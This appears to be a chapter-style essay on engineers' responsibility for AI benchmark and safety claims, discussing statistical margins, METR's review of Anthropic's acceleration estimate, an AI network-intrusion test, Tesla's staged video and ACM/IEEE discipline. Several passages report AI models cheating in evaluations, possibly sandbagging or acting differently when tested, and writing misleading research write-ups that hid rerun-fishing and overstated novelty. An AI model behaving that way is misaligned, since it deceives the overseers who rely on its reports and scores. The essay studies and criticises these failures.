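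That calculation assumes two independent samples, but most benchmarks give every model the same questions. In that case, only the questions on which the models differ help show which is better. Suppose the leader got every question right that its rival did, plus ten more. If the models were equally good, all ten differences would favor the same model only about once in 500 tests, so the lead is probably real. Now suppose the leader got 50 questions right that its rival missed, and the rival got 40 right that the leader missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The scores are 82% and 80% in both cases, so an engineer who has only the percentages can't tell which case applies and should ask for the question-by-question results.

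"82% on this benchmark" is still true. The margin of error becomes important when the text moves from the benchmark to the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, going from "Larkspur outscored two rivals on an English-language medical exam" to "Larkspur knows more medicine than its rivals" adds a claim about questions the models weren't asked.

### Problems that more questions won't solve

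A larger sample makes a test score more precise, but the score may still not measure the ability being claimed. For example, if the test questions were in the training data, a model may reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. The best check is to write new questions after training and keep them private.

Teams can also spoil a test by training on its questions. If Larkspur's engineers trained it on the four questions it had failed and then ran all 400 again, a perfect score would show that the repair worked on those four, but it would not justify the 0.75% bound. The team would need fresh questions for a new estimate. Under 3.11, it would also have to record both the failures and the repair.

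Choosing the best of several runs inflates a score, as happened with Meta's private variants of Llama 4, and so does choosing the best of several benchmarks. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. A developer that compared its model with an equally good rival on that many benchmarks would expect about five statistically significant leads by chance, and a launch post that showed only those five would look impressive.

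Other faults make a model look weaker than it is. Testers may write poor prompts, allow too few attempts or withhold tools that users will have. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation does little damage to a capability claim, because the product will probably do at least as well as advertised. But it can be disastrous for a safety claim. How far anyone can trust a statement that a model can't help build a weapon depends on how hard testers tried to get it to help.

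Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to look for such problems in the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced during its evaluation. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. This evidence is useful, but part of it relies on the developer's word, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

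Finally, people may not use the product the way the team tested it. Patients leave out symptoms and ask follow-up questions. Some users will try to make the system fail, and an average failure rate is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. If one question in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer, an attacker needs to find only one such question and can then share it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

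Uncertainty matters most when an estimate is close to a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI plausibly be the cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

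METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also had access to a private version of Anthropic's report.

Going by Brinsa's account in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the two versions differ in emphasis. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

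METR's criticism seems right. The public sentence was true of the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was almost at the threshold, or that Anthropic thought it might be over it. A sentence such as "about a factor of 2, and possibly more" would have been closer to what 3.09 requires. In Anthropic's defence, SiliconANGLE quotes the company as writing in the public report that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

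Anthropic has not disputed the general picture. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's separate estimate of the acceleration but did not address the criticism of the August report. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

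Most of METR's team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The benchmark analysis gave a factor of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An engineer who quotes a confidence interval should also mention the important sources of uncertainty that it leaves out.

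Caveats also tend to disappear as other people repeat a claim. When AP (2026) reported the finding, it said Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Engineers can make the most important qualification harder to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the number.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. White acknowledged that this made the work hard for others to verify. An engineer inside the company can have a well-founded belief based on secret evidence, but the public has to rely on whoever has seen it.

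### A result published with its flaws

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier simulation and no deliberately planted way in. The institute also gave several reasons for caution.

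The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warned that the results did not reflect how they would perform with safeguards on, as in public use. No security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error had also given the model extra access at the start.

Switching off the safeguards made sense if the aim was to measure the model's underlying ability, since attackers may get around them. But the missing defenders and the setup error probably made the task easier than a real attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which suggests that the network was still difficult. If that model had the same advantage from the setup error, the error alone can't explain the newer models' success.

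The institute was also careful in how it reported its results. It wrote that the two models had succeeded in "every completed run" rather than in every run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The institute also gave the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, $168, alongside the estimated $50 for the fastest run, which a company advertising a cheap security tool would have been tempted to publish alone.

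Twelve successes in 12 attempts support a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. (With so few trials, the exact formula is better than 3/n.) That bound applies to this network under these conditions. It doesn't estimate how often the model would break into companies in general, because the institute ran all 12 attempts on the same network. The title of its report names the simulation and makes no broader claim.

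A public institute can be this frank more easily because it has no product to sell, but a developer could do the same with little difficulty. Disclosing the setup error takes only a sentence, and omitting it would be far more embarrassing if someone else found it later.

### The evidence file

None of the codes lists the documents that an engineer should see before approving a claim. The clauses do imply most of them, however. For a capability claim, the file should contain:

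- the exact sentence, and what a reasonably well-informed reader would take it to mean;
- the version of the model that the team tested, with confirmation that it is the one the company will release;
- every run, including bad and abandoned ones, with the settings and the number of attempts;
- the number of questions, where they came from, and the margin of error;
- for a comparison, the rivals' settings and the results question by question;
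- a check for test questions in the training data;
- the significant failures, and what the team did about them;
- the name of someone outside the team who has compared the draft with the logs.

A team that keeps good records will already have nearly all of this. The amount of detail can also vary with the claim, so a modest statement about one exam needs only a few pages.

A safety claim needs everything in that file and more, because it is usually a claim that something will rarely or never happen. The team should define the harm and the unit of measurement, record who judged the answers, and estimate how many failures the judges would miss. It should report the upper bound on the failure rate beside the observed rate. The file should also describe attempts by people with enough time and skill to have a real chance of making the system fail, and any signs that the model behaved differently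 because it was being tested.

If the claim depends on a safeguard, the engineer also needs evidence that the safeguard is running in the product. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the disclosure as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, though the risk rating stayed no higher than "low". Test results from before the gap would not have helped find it. This is a good reason to reassess often, as the ACM Code advises, and to give every safety claim an expiry date by which the team must renew or withdraw it.

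Outside review and its terms also belong in the file. METR's summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful model. METR called the assessment preliminary and disclosed that it was unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that it had ten business days of access to the model for its own tests. It also said that most of its evidence was information from Anthropic. These details let readers judge how much weight to give the conclusion, which they could not do if told only that the model was "independently tested".

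The engineer with the draft announcement could probably put together the file for the exam score in an afternoon, if the team had kept its logs. But nobody could assemble the evidence that Larkspur is reliable enough for doctors' offices by the end of the day, and that is a safety claim as well as a capability claim. The engineer should fill in the average score and refuse to approve the reliability claim.

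## Who answers for a claim that engineers, marketers and lawyers write together?

If the engineer refuses to approve the reliability claim, the company may still publish it. Someone else can approve the announcement, or a marketer can reword it without consulting the engineer. Launch posts tend to have several authors, and the people who write the text often didn't run the tests.

### How a caveat disappears

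Larkspur's results might change like this on their way through the company:

| Person | What they write or say | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | "Four runs of an English multiple-choice medical exam: 91%, 88%, 87%, 86%. Four dangerous answers to 400 questions we wrote." | Every run, the settings, and where the questions came from |
| Researcher | "Up to 91% on a medical exam in English. 99% safe answers on our patient-style questions." | The results, and perhaps the settings |
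| Marketer | "Scores 91% on clinical questions and gives safe answers 99% of the time." | The researcher's summary, and what rivals advertise |
| Lawyer | The same sentence, with a footnote: "Not a substitute for medical advice." | The draft, the summary and the legal risks |
| Executive | "It gets nine out of ten medical questions right, and it's safe." | The approved sentence |

The researcher's "up to 91%" is true but doesn't show how far the other runs fell short. The marketer then cuts "up to", "exam" and "in English" to save space, perhaps in good faith, because nothing in the summary shows that those words matter. The lawyer asks whether the company has evidence for both figures and finds them in the summary. The footnote may help the company if a patient relies on a wrong answer, but it doesn't mention the other three runs. The evaluator would notice the problem at once but may not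 see the text until it is public.

Lost context seems to be a more common problem than false numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with its own tests of models from 2023 to 2025. Most of the scores matched closely. The comparison covered only one benchmark and one model per developer, but it suggests that the scores evaluators pass on are usually accurate. The test conditions are more easily left out, since few advertisements have room for details such as the software framework that ran the test. The Decoder mentions a study in which the programming scores of OpenAI's o1 model varied widely with that framework.

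A caveat can also survive but appear in a different document from the claim. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners in June 2026, it led with a record score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for its previous model. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed in the system card that the model sometimes cheats. METR (2026) also tested the model and did not consider any of its own numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The cheating may not have affected the record score at all, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would have had no reason to wonder whether it had.

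### What the SE Code asks of each person

Clause 1.01 of the SE Code requires engineers to accept full responsibility for their own work. Under clause 4.02, they may endorse only documents "either prepared under their supervision or within their areas of competence", and they must agree with what they endorse. The grammar leaves some doubt about whether the agreement requirement covers supervised documents, but it would be strange if it didn't, because engineers could then endorse their own team's report while believing it to be wrong.

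The engineer with the Larkspur announcement can endorse the exam scores after checking them. The model's fitness for doctors' offices is partly a medical question, and clause 7.08 advises engineers to call on other professionals when a matter is outside their competence. The best answer is often a limited endorsement, such as "I have checked the exam scores against the logs. I have not checked the safety claim and do not approve it." Without the second sentence, colleagues may take a reply about the scores as approval of the whole post. Companies can make this easier by asking for approval of each claim instead of a single approval for the whole post.

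Managers have two further duties. Clause 5.11 forbids them to ask a software engineer to do anything inconsistent with the SE Code, so a manager who insists on a signature despite the engineer's objection is in breach. Clause 5.12 forbids them to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project, which would include a marketer who asked where the 91% came from. Taking the marketer off the next launch could count as punishment even if their pay stayed the same.

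These two clauses apply to people who manage or lead software engineers. A chief executive who directs the engineering staff probably qualifies, but a marketing director usually doesn't, and neither does the company's lawyer, who is bound by the legal profession's rules. The SE Code therefore doesn't cover most of the people who worked on the Larkspur sentence.

Clause 8.08 partly closes that gap by telling engineers not to influence others to take any action that involves a breach. An engineer who would not personally write "91% on clinical questions" also shouldn't suggest it to the marketer. This holds even though a marketer arguably can't breach a code that doesn't apply to marketers. Otherwise, engineers could publish any misleading claim by getting a colleague in another department to write it, which can't be what the drafters wanted.

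### Does the engineer answer for a misleading sentence built on a true number?

There is a good case that the engineer should not have to answer for the marketer's choice of words. Clause 1.01 is about engineers' "own work", and the engineer's work was the measurement, which was correct. Companies reuse figures in sales decks and interviews for years, and nobody could keep track of every use. If engineers had to answer for all of them, they would have a reason to share fewer results, and the public would know less about the software. It also seems unfair to blame a junior evaluator for a vice-president's decision.

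The case for holding engineers responsible for the joint claim is that if everyone answers only for their own part, the public can be misled and nobody is responsible. The evaluator measured correctly, the marketer relied on a summary, the lawyer confirmed that the figures appeared in it, and the executive read out an approved line. The preamble to the SE Code includes indirect influence, stating that engineers can "enable others to do good or cause harm". Here the true number makes the misleading sentence believable, and the engineer may be the only person who knows why the sentence is misleading.

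An engineer's responsibility for a jointly written claim should depend on what they knew or could easily have foreseen. An engineer who is asked for "our best score for the launch post" and replies "91%" knows how the company will use the figure and can guess what readers will conclude, so they share responsibility for the resulting sentence even if they never saw it. An engineer who supplied all four scores, explained them, and first saw the sentence in the news has done nothing wrong up to that point. Once they have read it, however, they know that a misleading claim relies on their work, and saying nothing would be a choice.

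A marketer who failed to ask the engineer is still responsible for that failure, even if the engineer should have spoken up, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Engineers can protect themselves by agreeing to supply figures only if they see the final text.

### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through traffic in California to promote its self-driving technology. The opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons: "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, dictated that text, according to internal emails seen by Bloomberg and described in The Star's *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla’s self-driving capabilities* (2023). At about the same time, Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full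 self-driving.

Ashok Elluswamy was then a software engineer on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He sat in the back seat during filming, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*. By 2022 he was director of Autopilot software, and he testified about the video in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018.

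KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* summarises Elluswamy's testimony. The team made the demonstration at Musk's request. The car used a 3D map of a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs, and the team needed several takes to complete the route without human intervention. When the team tried to show the car parking itself, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park. A lawyer asked whether the video showed how Autopilot performed in production cars at the time. "It does not," Elluswamy answered. He said the intention was "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" but to portray "what was possible to build into the system".

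A company can legitimately use a demonstration to show what it hopes to build, but Tesla didn't label its video that way. The lawyer for Huang's family said featuring the video without a disclaimer was "obviously misleading", and Musk made the claim even broader when he tweeted, "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on the testimony. Its website said the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous", and the company has relied heavily on such warnings in court. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, a case about another fatal crash, Judge Kuntz (2025) described a similar message that drivers had to acknowledge before they first used Autosteer, the steering feature. A second message appeared each time they switched it on. Tesla's lawyers in that case called its public claims about the future of Autopilot "aspirational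 statements" that "have since proven true" (Quinn Emanuel's *Appellate Victory on Tesla’s Autopilot Technology* (2025)).

The warnings are relevant to whether a driver used the car carelessly, but they don't make the video accurate. People deciding whether to buy a Tesla could see the video long before they saw a warning. "Aspirational" is an odd description of "The car is driving itself", which is in the present tense. Later progress doesn't justify the engineer's claim either, because 6.07 is about the software as it was at the time.

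The courts have not settled the matter. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in a case over a 2019 crash in Florida, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida treated it as undisputed that the video included staged segments, but found no evidence that the driver had seen it. We can therefore infer little about the video from the jury's verdict against Tesla, which awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that the driver was the sole cause of the injuries and that the court should not have admitted Musk's statements. The judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026).

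None of this shows that Elluswamy approved the opening text or failed to object to it. But the engineers on the project knew about the map, the interventions and the fence, and viewers did not. An on-screen line such as "Prototype on a pre-mapped route, filmed after several attempts" would have corrected most of the false impression. Engineers who saw the finished video had good reason to ask for one.

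An engineer may know little about the evidence for safety claims about a product he worked on, as Tesla's case shows. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in 2025 that Autopilot "increases road safety by a factor of 10x". Two months later, jurors in the Florida case heard part of a deposition from a Tesla software engineer who had worked on Autopilot. Asked whether Tesla kept any documentation that could show whether its cars crashed less often with Autopilot on than off, he replied, "Not to my knowledge" (WPLG, 2025). Colleagues may have had such records, and he may have given the deposition well before the firm made its claim. But an engineer who knows of no evidence for such a figure should not endorse it.

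### What should an engineer do after objecting?

Several clauses of the SE Code together suggest an order for raising dissent, though the Code doesn't set out a procedure. Under 6.12, engineers who detect a significant violation should express their concerns to the people involved, unless this is "impossible, counter-productive, or dangerous". For a launch post, that means talking to whoever wrote the sentence. This may well be enough, because a marketer who cut "up to" can put it back after learning what it meant.

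If it isn't enough, the next step is a written report to the employer. Under clause 2.06, engineers should document the problem, collect evidence and report promptly when a project is likely to fail, break intellectual property law "or otherwise to be problematic". Clause 2.07 covers significant issues of social concern in software or related documents. For Larkspur, the report could be a one-page memo with the four exam scores, the four dangerous answers and a proposed correction. It should go to the lawyer as well as the manager, because the lawyer approved the sentence based only on the summary.

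Clause 6.13 allows for reports outside the company, directing engineers to report significant violations to "appropriate authorities" when it is clear that consulting the people involved is impossible, counter-productive or dangerous. It doesn't mention the most likely case, in which the company listens to the engineer and publishes the claim anyway. Read literally, 6.13 would not apply here, because consultation was possible and did no harm. A more sensible reading is that consultation becomes counter-productive once it only delays a correction while people rely on the claim.

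The duty in 1.04 to disclose dangers is more direct, because it doesn't require a failed consultation first. An engineer worried about dangerous medical answers can therefore go to a regulator sooner than one worried about an inflated exam score. The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of such dangers. In Communications of the ACM, they called 6.11 to 6.13 "the whistle-blowing clauses" and said they were meant to protect the public when defective development threatens its well-being.

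The SE Code does not specify who the appropriate authorities are. A medical regulator would be an obvious choice for Larkspur, and a consumer-protection agency for a misleading advertisement. Newspapers are harder to count as authorities, though The New York Times was the first to report some of the facts about Tesla's video, in 2021, using anonymous sources.

Reporting outside the company can conflict with clause 2.05, which requires engineers to keep their employer's confidential information private. The duty applies only where confidentiality is "consistent with the public interest and consistent with the law". Employers may reply that confidentiality means little if each engineer can decide when the public interest overrides it. The engineer may also have seen only part of the evidence and be wrong. But the disclosure must actually serve the public interest, whatever the engineer believes,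 and an engineer who skipped the internal steps will find that harder to show.

How much the engineer discloses matters too. Claiming 91% when the true average is 88% probably doesn't justify breaking a confidence. If the company won't correct the figure, the engineer can refuse to endorse the post and keep a record of the refusal. Selling the model to doctors' offices on an unsupported safety claim is more serious, and could justify giving a regulator the test results. The regulator can understand the problem without the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or patients' records, so handing those over wouldn't be justified.

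An engineer who follows all these steps can still lose their job. Clause 5.12 forbids managers to retaliate, but it gives the engineer no legal protection. That protection depends on local law and on what the engineer reported.

### When an AI model writes the draft

An AI model may now write the first draft of the researcher's summary or the marketer's sentence. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment that is a warning to anyone who approves such drafts. Epoch asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement, yet both models' write-ups implied success.

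The two models had raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were, although the models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on existing work. An engineer who published either text unchanged would also have had a problem under Clause 7.03 of the SE Code, which requires engineers to credit the work of others fully.

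Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Careful proofreading would not reveal the omission, because the text contains no obviously false sentence. Epoch's researchers had to look at what the models had done.

The experiment covered only one research task, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were cheating deliberately or were confused. Writing a launch post from results that people have already checked is much easier. Even so, when Epoch later tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, including drafting short research articles, its verdict on whether AI could do the work was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

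The SE Code places its duties on people, so under clause 1.01 an engineer who asks a model for a draft and passes it on is responsible for it as their own work. The model's involvement may explain how an error got in, but it doesn't excuse the engineer.

Clause 4.02 is harder to apply, because prompting a model may not count as supervising it. Supervision usually means following the work closely enough to correct it, and asking for 500 words and skimming the result doesn't meet that standard. An engineer who hasn't supervised the draft must at least be competent to judge it. In either case, the engineer must agree with the draft, which requires knowing enough about the tests to have an opinion. For the Larkspur announcement, this would mean counting the runs in the logs and looking for results that the draft doesn't mention.

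AI summaries create a further risk. A marketer who deletes "in English" at least knows that the words were there, but when a model reduces a long evaluation report to a paragraph, it may drop them with perhaps nobody knowing. Clark quotes researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on a related danger: when an AI agent confidently reports a wrong number, "nobody downstream can tell the difference". The approver should therefore compare the final text with the evaluator's original record, not with a summary that may have lost the same caveat.

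This checking uses up some of the time that the model saved, and Owen and Bye make the same complaint about AI research in general. Checking a launch post with a dozen factual claims takes little time. A system card of several hundred pages takes longer, but engineers can each endorse the sections they are competent to judge. If nobody has time to check a section against the logs, the company should leave it out until someone does.

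## Do ACM and IEEE discipline members over claims about products?

An engineer who approves an unchecked section of a system card takes responsibility for it under the SE Code, but faces no penalty unless somebody enforces the duty. ACM and IEEE both have disciplinary procedures that can end in expulsion. Neither appears to have announced a case about a misleading product claim. The cases they have made public concern other matters, such as corrupted peer review.

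### How ACM handles a complaint

The rules that ACM had in force in 2022 set out these steps:

1. Somebody submits a form that identifies the principles a member allegedly violated and describes the facts. The deadline is normally 180 days after the violation. The chair of COPE can accept a late complaint, or start a case without waiting for one.
2. The chair decides whether the complaint is within scope. One that lacks facts, or that the chair has good reason to think is in bad faith, ordinarily goes no further. The chair tells both sides the decision and sends the accused a copy of the complaint.
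3. ACM may offer to resolve the case by agreement. If the accused accepts, the matter stays confidential apart from what ACM must disclose to carry out the agreement or obey the law.
4. Otherwise there is a preliminary inquiry, which ACM tries to finish within six months. Staff or COPE members can interview people, read documents and consult experts who belong to ACM. The chair, in consultation with ACM's chief executive, then decides whether the member violated the ACM Code and recommends a penalty.
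5. A member who disagrees gets a hearing before the ACM Council, the society's governing body. The chair can offer a panel of three randomly selected Council members instead.
6. The Council votes by secret ballot on whether a violation probably occurred and justifies action, and then on the penalty. Each decision needs three-quarters of all Council members. On a panel, two of the three are enough.
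7. The member has 30 days to appeal to ACM's President, whose decision is final.

ACM's penalties start with a letter of admonishment. It can also bar people from its conferences, volunteer posts or publications, require counseling or community service, and suspend or expel them.

The rules use the same standard of proof as most civil lawsuits, "more likely than not." The voting requirement is much harder to meet. It counts all Council members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

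ACM finished updating the policy in March 2024, according to Wolf. Two later documents show changes. Wolf's report describes subcommittees of COPE that "investigate and decide complaints", and ACM now sends appeals to an Appeals Committee instead of the President. An appeal must contain new material or other substantive information that might change the decision. Neither document mentions the 180-day limit or the three-quarters vote, so ACM may have changed those too. If a subcommittee can now impose a penalty without the full Council, the written rules make discipline easier to carry out than before.

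### Does anyone enforce the SE Code?

These procedures all enforce the ACM Code. An article in Communications of the ACM (2023) on what the society should disclose about its cases lists three sets of policies whose violation can lead to sanctions: the publications policies, the harassment policy and the ACM Code. It doesn't list the SE Code. The reporting line run for IEEE accepts complaints under IEEE's constitution, bylaws, policies, code of ethics and code of conduct, and its instructions don't mention the SE Code either.

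Wolf and Flick (2024) write in *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics* that the IEEE Computer Society "does not have its own code of ethics" and that its members come under the IEEE Code. That is defensible, since the Computer Society shares the SE Code with ACM. But Wolf and Flick, who were the chair and vice chair of COPE, do not mention the SE Code when they discuss whom the societies' codes cover.

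Clause 6.07, the most exacting standard for public claims about software, seems to have no disciplinary procedure of its own, so anyone who wants ACM to act on a breach of it has to restate it as a breach of the ACM Code. This is easy for a deliberate falsehood, which Principle 1.3 covers, but harder for a careless claim. If Larkspur's engineer had approved "91% on clinical questions" without asking whether there were other runs, the complainant would probably have to rely on Principle 2.5, which requires thorough evaluations, and argue that nobody can evaluate a model thoroughly from a single score. That argument might succeed.

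### How many cases are there?

ACM receives 5 to 10 complaints a year under the ACM Code, by the account in Communications of the ACM, and 2 to 5 of them are within scope and have enough evidence to investigate. A table in the same article gives a higher figure of 5 to 10 investigations. The table's title refers to complaint submissions, so that number is probably the complaints received. (For harassment, however, the same column matches the smaller number that qualified for investigation, so the table is not consistent.)

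ACM has over 100,000 members, so even five investigations a year would be one for every 20,000 members. The figures cover the period after ACM revised its code in 2018, so there were perhaps 10 to 25 investigations by early 2023. ACM doesn't break them down by subject, but the table's one example of a Code violation is a conflict of interest at a venue outside ACM, which suggests that academic disputes are typical.

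Publishing misconduct gives ACM far more work. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 376 complaints under the society's publication policies between fiscal years 2017 and 2025. The society dismissed 95 without an investigation and had not resolved another 98. Of the 183 it decided, it upheld 115, or 63%. These counts may be incomplete, because the 2023 article put publication complaints at about 100 a year. In fiscal 2025, 62 of the 82 new complaints concerned authorship, including plagiarism, and only three concerned falsified research or similar misconduct.

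Some of the penalties are severe. ACM barred one conference organizer from its venues for 25 years for adding citations to other people's papers. In a case closer to the problem of unchecked AI drafts, several undergraduates used generative tools to list citations for a paper and didn't check that they were valid. Their co-author, a professor, admitted to not overseeing the work, and ACM barred the professor from contributing to any of its venues for a year.

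ACM has punished someone for failing to check what an AI system wrote. A false citation in a conference paper is hardly more harmful than a false error rate in a medical assistant's system card, but ACM controls only its own venues. When someone complains about a paper, ACM usually already has the text and the reviews, and it can reject or retract the work. A company publishes a launch post on its own website and keeps the test results behind it on its own servers.

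ACM's publications staff investigate only work that ACM has published or is considering, but ACM says that complaints about members over items it did not publish "may be referred" to COPE. A system card is such an item. If a developer's engineers submit inflated results from a system card to an ACM conference, the publications policies apply. An engineer may therefore be more likely to be disciplined for a paper that a few hundred specialists read than for an announcement that reaches millions.

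### What the published cases were about

The best-known member ACM has expelled is Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. ACM and IEEE set up a joint committee with professional investigators in early 2020, after both received complaints about two computer architecture conferences. ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) reported that several people had violated its publication policies, with penalties ranging from warning letters to a 15-year ban.

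The committee then filed a separate complaint against Li under the ACM Code. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, describes findings that Li gave a graduate student reviewers' confidential names and scores and had the student draft favourable comments for reviewers to post. Li also pressed the student to publish the paper after the student raised concerns that its results were incorrect or falsified. In June 2021 the Council voted unanimously to revoke Li's membership. The statement cites Principle 4.2, which treats violations of the Code as inconsistent with membership.

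The pressure on the student is the nearest thing in the published record to a case about technical claims. It resembles what clause 5.11 of the SE Code forbids managers to do, and an engineer whose manager insists on a doubtful benchmark score faces similar pressure. But the work was a research paper, and ACM based its case on Li's attack on peer review. ACM also had dozens of messages as evidence, which few complainants are likely to have.

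IEEE publishes less about its reasons for disciplining members. *Notice to Membership*, published in IEEE Spectrum, announced that the Board of Directors had suspended a senior member for five years for violating Section II, Subsection 8 of the IEEE Code, which forbids harassment. The commitment to honest and realistic claims is in Section I. The notice doesn't describe the conduct, and nothing in it suggests a dispute over engineering work.

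None of the violations that the societies thought serious enough to announce was a false statement to a product's users. These cases don't show what the societies decided in private.

### IEEE's narrower door

On 1 April 2021, IEEE introduced a new process with a central place to report misconduct, according to The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021). Anyone with personal knowledge of the facts can file a report, anonymously if they prefer. A subcommittee of the Ethics and Member Conduct Committee (EMCC) may then review the matter, gather information and prepare findings. Outcomes range from education to the loss of membership, according to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*. In the case of the suspended senior member, a hearing board found the violation and the Board of Directors imposed the sanction.

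IEEE would probably not accept a report about a post launching a product, because it accepts reports only about its own business and activities and refuses those about "any other organization, including the employers of members". It advises members with a concern about an employer to consult the employer or get their own counsel, although it has in the past supported some engineers who dissented at work.

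A complainant could try to get around this by accusing the engineer instead of the company. The list of reportable issues includes an "egregious ethical violation", defined as a serious violation of the IEEE Code, and every member has promised to be honest in stating claims. IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* also covers conduct that materially affects the society's reputation, which might include a prominent member lying about the safety of a widely used system. However, the same page requires a clear connection to IEEE's policies, operations or interests, and the restriction to IEEE's own activities is explicit. The most likely reading is that members promise honesty in all their work, but IEEE enforces that promise only for work done within IEEE.

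Such a limit has a practical justification. Members can challenge a society's discipline in court, where a judge will check whether the society followed its own rules. In a New York appeals court decision published by FindLaw, an IEEE member contested a ban from leadership posts. The court found that IEEE had followed its procedure, which included interviews, written questions and a way to appeal the first finding. IEEE could do this because the complaints came from other members and it could interview the people involved. Doing the same inside an uncooperative company would be much harder.

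### A complaint about a false safety claim

ACM's rules are broader than IEEE's. Under them, ACM expects members to follow its Code "in all of their professional activities", which include work for an employer.

A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) releases a model in January. The model's system card states that in testing it "refused every request" for help with attacks on hospital computers. The test logs show that it helped with 14 of the 500 requests. The evaluator who approved that section of the card had seen the logs. In September, a former colleague reads the card, remembers the results and decides to complain to ACM.

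#### Finding somebody to accuse

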